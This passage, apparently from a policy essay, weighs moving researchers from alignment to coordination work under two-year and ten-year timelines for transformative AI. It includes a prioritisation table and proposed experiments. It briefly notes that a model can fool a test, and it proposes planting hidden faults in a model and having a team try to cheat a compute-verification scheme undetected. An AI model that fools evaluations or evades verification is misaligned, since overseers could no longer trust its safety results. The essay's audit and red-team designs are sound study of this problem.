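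These are OpenAI's measurements of its own products, and it calls them preliminary. They support moving people whose main job is to improve scores on established tests, but not people who judge whether the tests measure the right thing. Some of those who move could become auditors, since knowing how a model can fool a test is more useful in that job than experience in politics.

### Two years or ten

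OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody knows whether it will succeed, or how soon such a system would transform the economy or the balance of power between states. How people can best spend their time depends heavily on the answers to these questions.

If transformative systems arrive within about two years, a new law on the European timetable would come too late, and a student starting a doctorate now wouldn't finish in time. People could still influence the audits, inspections and incident channels that governments and companies have already agreed to set up. Alignment work would also be urgent, especially checking the systems that companies plan to use as researchers, because errors in them could spread to everything they help build. Most theoretical work on cooperation could wait until AI can do it, as Shulman suggests, but groups of agents would need to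 be tested before then.

With ten years or more, the case for delegating cooperation research to AI systems is weaker. Companies and states would spend those years deploying systems that can interact but can't yet design safe ways to interact, so people would have to do that work. There would also be time to build verification technology and test it in small agreements. Paul Christiano argued for starting alignment research early partly because fields are hard to expand quickly, and the same reason applies to training inspectors and treaty lawyers. Rules that depend on citizens' bargaining power should also come early, before gradual disempowerment weakens it.

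| Kind of work | If about two years remain | If ten or more years remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults that have good tests | Leave most of it to AI, with people checking | The same |
| Judging whether advanced systems are safe | Top technical priority | Still needed, with time to train more people |
| Audits and talks already under way | Top governance priority | A basis for stronger institutions |
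| New laws, treaties and monitoring chips | Only where politicians are ready to act | Start now, because they are slow |
| Theory of cooperation between AI systems | Mostly leave to AI | Worth funding people to do |

Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should count a five-year project at about half its value, since it will be too late in one of them. To be the better choice, it would have to be more than twice as good as a project that pays off within a year.

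### Measuring what people add

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how much an expert adds to AI in alignment work and in coordination work. For alignment, they could secretly give a model a fault that no public test covers, then ask for an estimate of how safe the model is. For coordination, they could ask for a scheme to verify a limit on training large models, then pay a separate team to try to cheat without getting caught. An AI, an expert, and an expert using the AI would each attempt both tasks several times.

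If the expert greatly improved the AI's results on the verification scheme but hardly improved them on the safety estimate, there would be a strong reason to move people into coordination. The opposite result would support Kosoy and Shulman, at least on technical work. If the expert helped equally with both, the decision would again depend on how much risk each kind of work can remove. OpenAI could help by reporting success and intervention rates for alignment research separately, since its figures cover the whole research organization.

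An experiment of this kind can't show whether AI makes institutions faster. To find that out, researchers would have to record how long a rule takes to go from first draft to first penalty, and check whether that time falls as lawmakers and negotiators use more AI. If drafting takes days but ratification still takes years, people who can speed up ratification will be more valuable than additional drafters.
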